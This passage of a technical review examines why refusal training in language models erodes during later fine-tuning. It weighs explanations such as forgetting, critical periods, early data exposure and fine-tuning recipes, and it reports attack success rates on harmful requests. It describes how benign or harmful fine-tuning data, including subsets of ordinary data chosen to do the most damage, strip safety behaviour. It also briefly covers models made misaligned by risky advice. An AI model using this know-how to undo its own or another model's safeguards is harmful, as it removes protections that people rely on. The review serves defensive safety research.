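where $s$ is the probability of a safe answer, $a_i$ is the share of safe answers that use token $i$, and $b_j$ is the same for unsafe answers. Take $s = 0.9$ and unsafe answers spread evenly over ten tokens. If every refusal uses the same token, the push is $-0.9 + 0.01 = -0.89$. If refusals are spread evenly over ten tokens, it is only $-0.09 + 0.01 = -0.08$. Uniform refusals should therefore be easier to lose.

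Huang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B with four sets of refusals, ranging from a single fixed sentence to answers in ten styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on narrower sets lost safety faster when later fine-tuned on either unsafe answers or Alpaca. All the models had trained on Alpaca just before their safety training, so the Alpaca result was a return to familiar material rather than a case of unrelated data undoing safety. Reversal also happened in the opposite direction, with models trained on bad advice losing their misaligned behaviour within a few steps of training on good advice.

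Huang and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B up to 1,024 steps of safety training, then trained it on unsafe answers until its safety score returned to the starting level. In one run, the model still gave the tokens of the original safe answers a typical probability of about 35%, compared with 25% before any safety training. Since the model's output distribution had not reverted along with its behaviour, a pull towards pretraining can't be the full explanation.

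### Forgetting and replay

Neural networks lose safety training in much the same way they lose other skills. When a network trains on one task and then on another, its performance on the first often collapses, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. As with refusal, this happens because the loss covers only the new data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example, in which a model with 2 million weights learned to add numbers, then reverse digits, then sort them, then add modulo 1,000. Its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next.

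The standard remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{replay}}.$$

A step that would damage an old skill now raises the second term, so the gradient points away from it. The strength $\lambda$ sets how much the old data count. In the toy example, replay eliminated forgetting, even though the model had generated the old examples itself. In *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026), a model kept a substantial amount of its earlier knowledge when replayed text made up only 10% of the mixture. Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) reports that replaying general text made the new data up to 1.87 times as efficient in small models.

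Replay protects only the behaviours it rehearses, so a developer who wants to keep refusals has to replay refusals, as Qi and colleagues did with partial success in 2023. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) applied several methods from research on forgetting to models fine-tuned for mathematics, sentiment classification and code. The methods reduced the loss of safety with both benign and poisoned data, and the best was a form of replay that also stores the model's earlier outputs. This result would be expected if models lose refusal the way they lose any other unrehearsed skill. Elasticity adds the claim that large datasets outweigh small ones, but ordinary forgetting can explain the result without it.

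One observation by Marek and colleagues does fit elasticity well. When they gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the marker that opens a document, with no request, the model wrote text that resembled pretraining data, such as the start of a research abstract or a computer program. The pretraining distribution was still easy to elicit after full post-training.

### Longer pretraining, more sensitive weights

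In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Jacob Mitchell Springer, Sachin Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model lose more of what it learned in pretraining when it is fine-tuned. This is the opposite of what we would expect if dataset size worked like the stiffness of a spring. They took checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an early model from the Allen Institute, at different points in pretraining and fine-tuned each one to follow instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning, it scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on standard question-answering tests, roughly level with a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. It did not appear in the 7-billion-weight OLMo with up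 to 3 trillion tokens.

The proposed cause is progressive sensitivity, meaning that the same change to the weights does more damage the longer a model has been pretrained. To isolate it, Jacob Springer and colleagues pretrained models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise hurt predictions of pretraining text more in models that had seen more tokens, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate.

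A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Pretraining learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. If feature $n$ has strength $\sigma_n$, the weight matrices have width $d$, and the noise has variance $v$, then learning that feature changes the loss after noise by at least

$$(2dv - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Suppose $2dv = 0.3$. For a feature of strength 1, the expression is $-0.7$, so learning it can improve the model despite the noise. For a feature of strength 0.1, it is $+0.02$, so the noise does more harm than the feature does good. Late in pretraining, only weak features are left to learn, and learning each one makes the noisy model slightly worse.

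Progressive sensitivity is another possible explanation for the TinyLlama result, in which longer pretraining made safety collapse faster. The later checkpoints may simply have been more sensitive to all changes. The main cause of that sensitivity may not be the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, point to the learning rate, which developers usually lower as pretraining goes on. In SmolLM3, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply once the rate began to fall. Forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point. This evidence is mostly correlational. The learning rate also can't fully replace the number of tokens as an explanation, because Jacob Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models and still found that more tokens meant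 more sensitivity.

A third possible explanation is limited capacity. Marek and colleagues found that a small model trained on 17,000 tokens per weight could not learn Spanish without losing some of its English, while one trained on 20 tokens per weight could. All three groups measured the loss of general abilities. It is plausible, but still a guess, that refusals also become more fragile with longer pretraining.

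### Repeated cycles of good and bad training

If models have a preferred state, training them back and forth should reveal it. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on 6,000 financial questions, each with a sound and a risky answer. Some runs trained the model on the risky answers, then the sound ones, then the risky ones again. Other runs started and ended with the sound answers. During training, they asked the model eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and counted the misaligned answers.

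In an experiment by Rao and colleagues, about 40 examples of sound advice realigned a misaligned model, which then stayed aligned through a second round of training on risky advice. This seemed to show a strong pull towards good behaviour, but the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the risky advice misaligned the model again. Other experiments that infer a pull from how quickly a model returns to its earlier behaviour could have the same flaw, especially if their good and bad answers come from different sources.

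The study started with a post-trained model, so a quick return to good behaviour would have been a return to its post-trained state. That would support the view that models revert to their previous state, rather than to pretraining in particular. The study is weak evidence either way because it used one model and mainly one kind of advice. It also concerns emergent misalignment, and the researchers saw no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests, so their cycles hardly affected refusal.

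### How little post-training has to add

Elasticity is related to the older superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and others proposed in 2023. Under this hypothesis, a model gains almost all of its knowledge and ability in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it which style of answer to use. If so, safety training may leave little for later fine-tuning to undo.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* turns this into something measurable. The complexity of a task $T$ at performance level $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, is the length of the shortest program that reaches that level with the model's help:

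$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}.$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or extra weights, all of which count towards its length. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so any working program gives only an upper bound. The bounds in the study are low. Its three pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of school mathematics problems without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph, raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised the 7B model's score for translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4.

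The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best performance in mathematics, while programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained version. Post-training therefore makes existing abilities much easier to reach, which is a larger effect than the word "superficial" suggests.

None of the tasks involved refusal. The number of bits needed to add a behaviour also doesn't determine how long it lasts, since a one-bit rule could be very durable if many parts of the network enforced it. Researchers could apply the same measure directly to safety by finding the shortest program that restores compliance in models with different safety training. The superficial alignment hypothesis makes it plausible that this program would be short, but it doesn't favour elasticity over the view that safety training changes only the first few words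 of a response.

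## The view that what is learned early lasts longer

A fourth explanation for why refusal is fragile is that the model learns it too late. By the time safety training starts, the network has settled into a way of representing text, and the model can make only small adjustments, which later training easily undoes. If this is right, the same examples would have had a more lasting effect had the model seen them earlier, so it would help to move some of the existing safety data into pretraining. The elasticity view instead attributes the fragility to how little data teaches refusal, which suggests that developers should collect more safety data.

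### Critical periods

The idea comes from biology. A kitten with one eye covered early in life can permanently lose vision in that eye, and people who had cataracts as small children may never see normally through the affected eye, even after surgery. Biologists call an early phase like this, whose effects later experience cannot fully reverse, a critical period. The usual explanation is that chemical changes make the brain harder to rewire as it ages. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, but *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2017) found, surprisingly, that they have critical periods too.

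In one experiment, researchers trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes. They first trained it on blurred images, made by shrinking each photograph from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained it on sharp images for another 160 epochs, the same number as a comparison network that never saw blurred ones. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never matched the comparison network, and in the worst cases its final error rate was about three times as high. In a second experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none once accuracy had levelled off.

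Only some disturbances had this effect. Networks that began with upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered fully, and pure noise did less harm than blur. Achille and colleagues argue that a network trained on blurred images learns, falsely, that images have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images. An upside-down photograph still has the same edges and textures, so the low-level features learned from it remain useful. The shuffled labels, which left no lasting damage, are probably the closest analogue to safety training, since the network later had to attach different outputs to features it already had.

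The researchers also tracked the total Fisher information in the weights,

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\|^2\big],$$

which measures how strongly the outputs depend on the weights overall. It rose steeply during the early, fast phase of learning and then fell, even though accuracy kept improving slightly. Sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it. In their interpretation, the network builds its important connections early and afterwards cannot redistribute them. A network that saw sharp images from the start relied mostly on its middle layers. With blur until epoch 100, the upper layers did more of the work, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped after the blur had gone.

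Part of the fall in Fisher information may only reflect the network's growing confidence, as in the earlier one-weight example. A network that is nearly certain of its answers has low Fisher information whether or not it can still learn. The pattern also may not carry over to language models, since Jacob Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining made them more sensitive to small weight changes.

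### How a head start grows

*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (Kleinman, Achille and Soatto, 2023) shows that critical periods also appear in much simpler networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Stacking such layers adds nothing to what the network can represent, but it changes how the network learns.

In one set-up, two separate stacks of layers process the same input, like two eyes, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose the task requires a feature of strength $S$, and the stacks currently supply $K_a$ and $K_b$ of it. If each stack has $D$ layers that start out equally strong, the equations of training reduce to

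$$\frac{dK_a}{dt} \propto K_a^{\,2 - 2/D}\,(S - K_a - K_b),$$

and likewise for $K_b$. The bracket is the part of the feature that the network has yet to learn. The factor in front means that, with two or more layers, a stack learns faster the more it already knows.

In an example with $S = 10$, both stacks start at 0.01, and stack $b$ is kept from learning until stack $a$ reaches 1. If each stack has two layers, its growth is proportional to its current strength, so the ratio of 100 to 1 persists and the stacks end at about 9.9 and 0.1. If each has one layer, both grow at the same rate once $b$ starts learning, so only the difference of 0.99 persists and they end at about 5.5 and 4.5. If the interruption comes when the two stacks already add up to 10, the bracket is zero and the interruption changes nothing.

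Simulations with four-layer stacks followed this pattern. When the researchers blocked one stack for the first 150 epochs, the other learned every feature. A block of the same length starting at epoch 400 affected only features the network had not yet learned, and one starting at epoch 750 had almost no effect.

The finished network gave the same outputs in all these cases and differed only in how the work was divided within it. To find an effect on performance, Kleinman and colleagues gave deep linear networks another task, filling in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 matrix. They trained the networks on one matrix, then on another built from fewer independent patterns. Long training on the first matrix left lasting errors on the second when the networks were given 2,000 of the 10,000 entries, but not when they were given 3,000 or 4,000.

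The early solution therefore survived only where later data did not determine the answer. This is a problem for the fourth explanation, because a benign fine-tuning dataset also does not determine how the model should answer harmful requests. By the same logic, what safety training taught about those requests should survive fine-tuning.

### Resetting the learning rate

The lasting damage from blur may come more from the training schedule than from the network. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment with a standard image network and got the same drop in accuracy. The learning rate started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% per epoch, so a network trained on blurred images for 100 epochs began training on sharp ones at a rate of about 0.005, a twentieth of the starting rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to 0.1 at that point, the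 drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

Resetting the learning rate also worked for a related problem called warm-starting, in which a network that first trains on a small part of the data ends up worse than one that has all of it from the start. When the network was pretrained on 1,000 clean images, the reset removed the gap. Larger resets generally gave better results, and resetting to a value below the current rate made them worse.

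Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a constant learning rate, which shows that a falling rate is not necessary for the effect. But their constant rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment, so the network never took large steps. The control therefore does not show that a network would stay stuck if it could take large steps again.

The learning rate usually falls during language model pretraining too, so some of what looks like an effect of training order could come from smaller weight updates late in training.

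### First languages that do not last

Language is the best-known human example of a critical period. Adults find a new language harder to learn than children do, and they rarely forget their first one completely, even after decades abroad. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) looked for both effects in GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two older models with fewer than 140 million weights. They trained the models from scratch on 600 million tokens of one language, repeated for six epochs, and then on the same amount of another, pairing English with either German or Finnish.

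Neither effect appeared. Models that started on the second language late learned it about as well as models that had alternated between the two from the start, or slightly better. When training switched to the second language, the models quickly forgot almost all of the first. Extending the training to 48 epochs per language did not prevent this, but continuing to mix in text from the first language did.

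This result is the clearest evidence against the simple claim that early learning lasts. The model was trained on the first language from the first step, with as much data as for the second and, in the longer runs, for 48 epochs. Still, the second stage involved far more training than typical fine-tuning, and the experiment did not test whether a language learned late would have been forgotten even faster.

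Constantinescu and colleagues artificially produced a critical period by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language, as measured by Fisher information. The models then kept more of that language and learned less of the second. Keeping performance on the first language at its original level raised the loss on the second by about 1.5, so the model gave the correct token less than a quarter of the probability it would otherwise have given it.

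A model can retain something of a language even after losing the ability to recognize it. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched abruptly to another, to imitate children adopted into a new country. They kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up, so that a falling rate could not preserve the early learning. In the German-to-French models, accuracy on German fell within 4,000 updates to 25.9%, barely above the 25.4% the system reached when given the wrong audio. Yet these models relearned German to a fixed standard in 14% fewer updates than models previously trained only on French, and in 13% fewer than models that had started with English.

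The traces were mainly in the lowest four of the twelve layers that process sound, below the level at which the network distinguishes individual speech sounds. Swapping these layers with those of a model never trained on German shrank the relearning advantage the most. On average, the traces peaked after about 5,000 to 6,700 updates of early training and then slowly weakened as it continued.

In the blur experiments, too, the lasting effects involved low-level features. Plantinga and colleagues suggest that these features are hard to change because everything above depends on them, whereas higher-level features are easy to change. Refusal depends on what a request means, so it is probably one of the higher-level features. Only teaching it earlier might then leave a trace without preserving the behaviour.

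### Hard to teach and easy to lose

Most of these experiments concern how early training limits what a network can learn later. Such limits do not imply that late learning is easily lost. If pretraining made a model so rigid that safety training could make only shallow changes, the same rigidity should also make it hard for a later user to remove the refusals.

Researchers call this kind of rigidity loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, which is the loss of old material, it makes a network worse at learning new material in a fixed amount of training. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) measured it in language models with 5 to 314 million weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. The models trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then repeated the cycle with fresh text.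 After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and recorded how quickly its loss fell.

At first, knowing more languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese, but eventually every model got worse at it. The larger the model, the later this happened. A fitted curve puts the onset at

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights. With the unrounded exponent of 0.8269, a model with 1 billion weights would reach this point after about 1.8 trillion tokens and one with 7 billion after about 9 trillion. For 32 billion weights, the formula gives roughly 32 trillion tokens, far more than the 5.9 trillion on which the Olmo 3 models trained. The last figure extrapolates a hundredfold beyond the largest model in the study, so it is only a rough guide. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when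 all eight languages were mixed together throughout, so abrupt changes of data are not the only cause.

If the formula is roughly right, many current models have not trained long enough to lose much plasticity. Even if they had, that loss would help explain why safety training is shallow, but not why ten examples can undo it.

The fourth explanation depends on a more specific result, that the same material lasts longer if a model learns it early rather than late. Testing this requires models that learn the material equally well but at different points in training, and then go through the same further training.

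### Early exposure

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models on C4, a large collection of web text, post-trained them on a smaller, specialised dataset, and then fine-tuned them on a different one. In some runs, they mixed part of the post-training data into pretraining, which they call early exposure. The post-training and fine-tuning datasets were music then chemistry, music then instructions, instructions then chemistry, and instructions then music. Most experiments used models with 135 million weights, pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. Others used models with 1 billion weights, pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

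In the first experiment, the models saw different shares of the music data during pretraining, from none to all of it, and saw it only once. They then trained on music until they stopped improving, and afterwards on chemistry. Right after the music stage, all the models had nearly the same loss on music. After the chemistry stage, the models with more early exposure had kept more of what they had learned about music. A developer who tests refusal at the end of safety training may likewise learn almost nothing about how long it will last.

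However, the models with early exposure had also seen more music in total, so the next experiment fixed the total at a single pass through the music data. For example, a model with a quarter of its 300 million music tokens in pretraining saw 75 million early and 225 million later. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music immediately after post-training but better at it after fine-tuning on chemistry. This is the best evidence for the fourth explanation, because only the timing of the music data differed.

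Feng and colleagues report that retention improved consistently as the share of data used in pretraining rose, and they tested shares up to 100%. If retention improved at every step, it was best when all the data went into pretraining. This does not quite fit their conclusion that splitting the data between the two stages gives the best retention. A split still makes sense for a developer who also cares about performance at release. In either case, some early exposure was better than none.

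Gentle enough fine-tuning preserves old skills simply because the model hardly changes. In the main comparison, the researchers therefore varied the settings of both later stages and compared models at equal loss on the new task. In models with 135 million weights, early exposure improved the trade-off between old and new skills in all four combinations. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved it further when applied in post-training. So did replaying a little web text at that stage, although in the larger models replay alone did little for retention.

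Earlier work that Feng and colleagues cite found that mixing specialist text into pretraining slightly improved results in the specialist field, even before any further fine-tuning, and reduced forgetting of general knowledge. The gains were largest for fields whose text is unlike ordinary web text. Very small datasets were a problem because a long pretraining run repeated them so often that the model began to memorise them.

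### A linear model of early exposure

It is surprising that a few per cent of the pretraining data should still matter two stages later. Feng and colleagues offer an explanation based on a network with two linear layers, $y = W_1 W_2 x$. Each stage of training asks the network to match a target matrix made up of separate features, and each feature has a strength. There are three kinds:

- Shared features have the same strength in every stage.
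- Inconsistent features occur in every stage, but post-training requires a greater strength than pretraining or fine-tuning does.
- Specialised features occur only in the post-training data.

As in the linear model of Jacob Springer and colleagues, the network learns its strongest features first, and pretraining ends before it gets to the weakest. Suppose a specialised feature has strength $\beta$ in the post-training data. Without early exposure, its strength in pretraining is zero, so the network doesn't learn it there. If a share $\alpha$ of the pretraining data comes from the post-training set, the strength becomes $\alpha\beta$. If $\beta = 4$ and pretraining is long enough to learn any feature stronger than 0.1, a share of 1% gives 0.04, which is too weak. A share of 3%, about the largest in the experiments with small models, gives 0.12, which is enough. A small share can therefore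 determine whether the network learns the feature in pretraining, provided the feature is strong enough in the specialised data.

In post-training, each feature changes at a rate proportional to its current strength, so a feature at zero stays there. A network without early exposure can therefore improve only by adjusting the inconsistent features. Later fine-tuning moves these back towards their earlier values, but it doesn't change specialised features because nothing in the new data activates them.

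The effect appears when we add an inconsistent feature, whose target strength is 3 in post-training and 1 in the other two stages. The loss on the post-training task is the sum of the squared errors in strength.

| | Inconsistent feature | Specialised feature | Loss on post-training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early exposure, after post-training | 3 | 0 | 16 |
| No early exposure, after fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 20 |
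| Early exposure, after post-training | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Early exposure, after fine-tuning | 1 | 4 | 4 |

After fine-tuning, the network with early exposure is far better at the post-training task, but it was already far better before fine-tuning, and both networks get worse by the same amount. The real models had nearly equal losses after post-training, and their losses differed only later. This simple version can't reproduce that result because one feature can't substitute for another. A real network can probably reach the same performance in different ways, some of which last longer.

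In the formal theorem, the network without early exposure does lose more. But the theorem assumes that early exposure makes the network learn the specialised features in place of the inconsistent ones, and its assumptions contradict each other. With strengths of 1 and 3 for the inconsistent feature, one condition requires $\beta$ to be less than 1, while another requires $\alpha\beta$ to be greater than $1 + 2\alpha$. No share $\alpha$ satisfies both. The example above drops both conditions. The theorem also compares only the increase in loss, so a network that never learned the task well could count as the more durable one. The rule that zero stays zero is another idealisation, since real weights are rarely exactly zero and long post-training could still build the missing features.

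The linear model is therefore best taken as an illustration of the idea, which may well be right, that a skill lasts longer if it has its own features and later data do not change them. For refusal, these would be features that only harmful requests activate. Mathematics problems would not activate them, so early exposure should help against benign fine-tuning. There is no reason to expect the same protection against an attack, because harmful examples would activate them.

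The idea also fits the finding by Ponkshe and colleagues that the main directions of post-training matter for learning in general, not just for safety. They studied conventionally post-trained models, which, on this account, would have to build refusal out of shared features.

### From music to refusal

None of the four combinations involved refusal, although other researchers have varied the timing of safety data itself. The closest skill in the main experiments is following instructions, which, like refusal, concerns how a model responds rather than what it knows. The results for this skill are also the least consistent. In the 1-billion-weight models, early exposure to instructions did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping that skill and learning the new task, though it did for music.

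A later experiment with the larger models, using Tulu 3 followed by fine-tuning on music, was more encouraging. Tulu 3 is a modern post-training mixture that covers chat, mathematics, code and some safety data. Early exposure again improved the trade-off, but the loss was averaged over the whole mixture, so the result is only weak evidence about the safety examples in particular. Loss is also a poor guide to refusal in general, because a modest change in the probability of the first word can turn a refusal into compliance while barely changing the average loss over a long answer.

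Feng and colleagues also looked for the effect in OLMo 2 7B, an existing open model whose pretraining data they could not control. They used the pretrained model's loss on each post-training example to estimate how familiar it already was. They then fine-tuned the post-trained model on chemistry text and measured how much it forgot 50,000 of these examples. It forgot the unfamiliar ones more. Among examples that the post-trained model had predicted equally well, it forgot the familiar ones only about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. This is a correlation, and the model may retain familiar examples for other reasons, such as their wording being common in all kinds of text, including the chemistry data.

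If familiarity protects a behaviour, some parts of a refusal should last longer than others. The pretrained models that Qi and colleagues tested usually continued a refusal once it had begun but mostly complied when they generated the opening themselves, so continuing a refusal seems more familiar than starting one. Fine-tuning should then weaken the opening first and leave the ability to continue a refusal mostly intact. Measuring the loss on each part before and after benign fine-tuning would be an easy way to test this.

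## The view that the fine-tuning recipe is at fault, and ways to constrain it

Unlike the first four explanations, which place the weakness in the safety-trained model itself, the fifth places much of it in the later fine-tuning. Developers usually pick the learning rate, batch size and number of steps that do best on the new task, and they may be able to get nearly the same performance from settings that leave refusal mostly intact. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite view, that gaining a new skill always reduces safety somewhat, and derives limits on the trade-off. The two views are compatible, because ordinary recipes may still fall short of the best possible one.

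### Smaller steps

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) make the strongest case for blaming the recipe. They first fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly with the settings of earlier studies (a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of eight). The fine-tuned model complied with 15.96% of 520 harmful requests. They then varied the learning rate, the batch size and gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients of several batches before updating the model. Where gentler settings slowed learning, they trained for more epochs.

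Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation all reduced the attack success rate (ASR). The best combination lowered it to 4.62%. The model scored 4.89 on MT-Bench, compared with 4.46 for ordinary fine-tuning. MT-Bench is a set of general questions on which a judge model grades answers from 1 to 10.

The learning rate also explains why Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that the number of epochs made little difference. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the model lost its refusals early, and further training did not restore them. A lower learning rate gave an attack success rate of 8.56% instead of 15.56%, with similar general performance.

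These results fit well with the view that refusal depends on sensitive directions. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the weights, refusal disappeared at a standard deviation of 0.004, where general performance had only begun to decline. Large steps do more damage to a behaviour this sensitive, so both the recipe and the model contribute to the loss of refusal.

The attack success rates (ASR) are probably somewhat too low because they come from keyword matching, which counts a reply as safe if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "illegal" and even "Hello!". A GPT-4o judge confirmed the direction of the change, though. The improvement was much smaller on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where compliance fell only from 57.5% to 48.9%. Some of that compliance may predate fine-tuning.

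It is less clear whether gentle settings reduce task performance. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks at learning rates of 0.00002 and 0.0002. The higher rate did far more damage to safety but also gave better accuracy on most tasks. However, their standard run lasted one epoch, while Kim and colleagues trained longer at low rates to make up for the slower learning. A developer who can train for more epochs may not lose much accuracy. Gentle settings also did not keep every model safe. Mistral-7B, which complied with 65.5% of one set of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, became considerably less safe even at the lower rate.

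### Averaging the weights

Kim and colleagues got a further improvement from an exponential moving average of the weights, which they update after every training step:

$$\bar\theta_t = m\,\bar\theta_{t-1} + (1 - m)\,\theta_t.$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after step $t$, $\bar\theta_t$ is the average, and $m$ sets how much of the old average to keep. They also compared several standard remedies for forgetting. The table gives the ASR in per cent and the MT-Bench score for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

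| Method | Dolly, ASR | Dolly, score | Alpaca, ASR | Alpaca, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96 | 4.46 | 18.46 | 4.98 |
| Best settings | 4.62 | 4.89 | 8.08 | 4.67 |
| Weight averaging | 2.70 | 4.33 | 3.08 | 5.38 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 14.42 | 3.81 | 18.46 | 4.13 |
| Gradient projection | 0.58 | 3.81 | 2.31 | 4.16 |
| Safety examples mixed in | 4.81 | 4.30 | 9.81 | 4.97 |

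Kim and colleagues report a score of 4.46 for ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly but 3.88 elsewhere, so small differences in the scores mean little. The drop in attack success rate from averaging is much larger, and it also appeared in Qwen2.5-3B (from 63.5% to 3.1%) and Phi-3 (from 49.0% to 1.5%).

They attribute the benefit to the average retaining some of the original, safe weights. The benefit may be real, but the published formula doesn't support this explanation. With $m = 0.25$, the setting they prefer, the original weights' share of the average shrinks to a quarter of its previous value at every step. After ten steps it is about one millionth, and an epoch of Dolly takes at least 900 steps, so the average ends up almost identical to the latest weights. If the procedure instead restarts each step from the average, the formula reduces to ordinary training with the learning rate cut by a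 quarter, which seems too small a change to explain the result.

The reason a direct mixture of the original and fine-tuned weights would work is easier to see. Kim and colleagues also tried this, and Farn, Su and colleagues (2025) built a defence on it in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. Suppose the task loss is quadratic along the path between the two sets of weights and lowest at the fine-tuned end, while the damage to refusal grows with the square of the distance from the original weights. Moving halfway back then keeps three quarters of the improvement on the task but only one quarter of the damage to refusal. Real losses are not exactly quadratic, but the last part of the path often improves the task least and damages refusal most.

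### The prompt format

Developers often put a safety prompt before the user's request, telling the model to be helpful but avoid harm. In an older study, *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that using the same prompt in fine-tuning and deployment makes the damage worse, even though doing so seems natural. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K three times with each prompt format and tested it on 400 direct harmful requests.

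| Safety prompt | ASR | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In neither stage | 11.00% | 33.39% |
| In both stages | 18.08% | 33.51% |
| Only in fine-tuning | 6.83% | 31.59% |
| Only in deployment | 1.08% | 30.00% |

Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate (ASR) was 0% with the safety prompt and 2.75% without it. Kaifeng Lyu and colleagues recommend leaving the prompt out during fine-tuning and adding it afterwards. They reason that a model is most likely to show what it learned in fine-tuning when the input has the same format as the fine-tuning data. If the safety prompt never appears next to a mathematics problem, training has less opportunity to weaken the prompt's effect.

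The method lowers accuracy by about three points but adds almost no computing time. It requires the developer to control the prompt in deployment, and the model remains less safe without it.

### Which data do the damage

The recipe cannot be the only cause, because some datasets weaken safety far more than others under similar settings. Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2 on Orca, a collection of instructions with detailed answers from GPT-4. The attack success rate was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.19% after 50,000. One possible reason is that GPT-4's answers resemble what a chat model would write anyway, so learning them requires smaller changes to the model.

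Some training examples also damage refusal more than others. He and colleagues (2024) and Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter!*, found that certain small subsets of ordinary datasets can damage it far more than random subsets of the same size. A toxicity filter wouldn't flag these examples, so a provider can't rely on filtering alone. The learning rate still matters, and Guan and colleagues suggest lowering it as a simple mitigation.

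Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, look instead at how the fine-tuning data relate to the original safety data. They hypothesize that refusal is more fragile when the two are similar, because the model learned to refuse from a narrow range of examples that later training then disturbs. To test this, they controlled the safety training by training the pretrained Llama-2-7B on 52,000 ordinary conversations and 5,000 refusals from a pool of 7,774. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they chose the refusals most similar to it, the least similar, or a random set. They measured similarity as the cosine similarity of the model's internal activity at the end of each example.

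After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on the most similar refusals gave harmful answers to 44.7% of the test prompts, compared with 39.7% for the model trained on the least similar. After fine-tuning on Samsum, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. These gaps are small given that a rate near 40% on a few hundred prompts has a margin of error of about five points either way. They might be larger if the two sets of refusals overlapped less. Each set has 5,000 refusals drawn from the same 7,774, so they must share at least 2,226.

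The largest gap, which Hsiung and colleagues emphasise, was 10.3 points for Llama-2-13B on Samsum (80.3% against 70.0%). But on average across the datasets, the models trained on similar refusals were already about six points less safe before this fine-tuning, so similarity may not have caused the whole gap. With explicitly harmful data, the 7B result went slightly the other way, at 67.0% for similar refusals and 69.7% for dissimilar ones.

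The number of refusals made a larger difference. With all 7,774 refusals, the 7B model gave harmful answers in 32.3% of cases after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 29.7% after fine-tuning on Samsum, lower rates than with any subset of 5,000. The full set includes every refusal that resembles the new data, so there is no reason to discard them.

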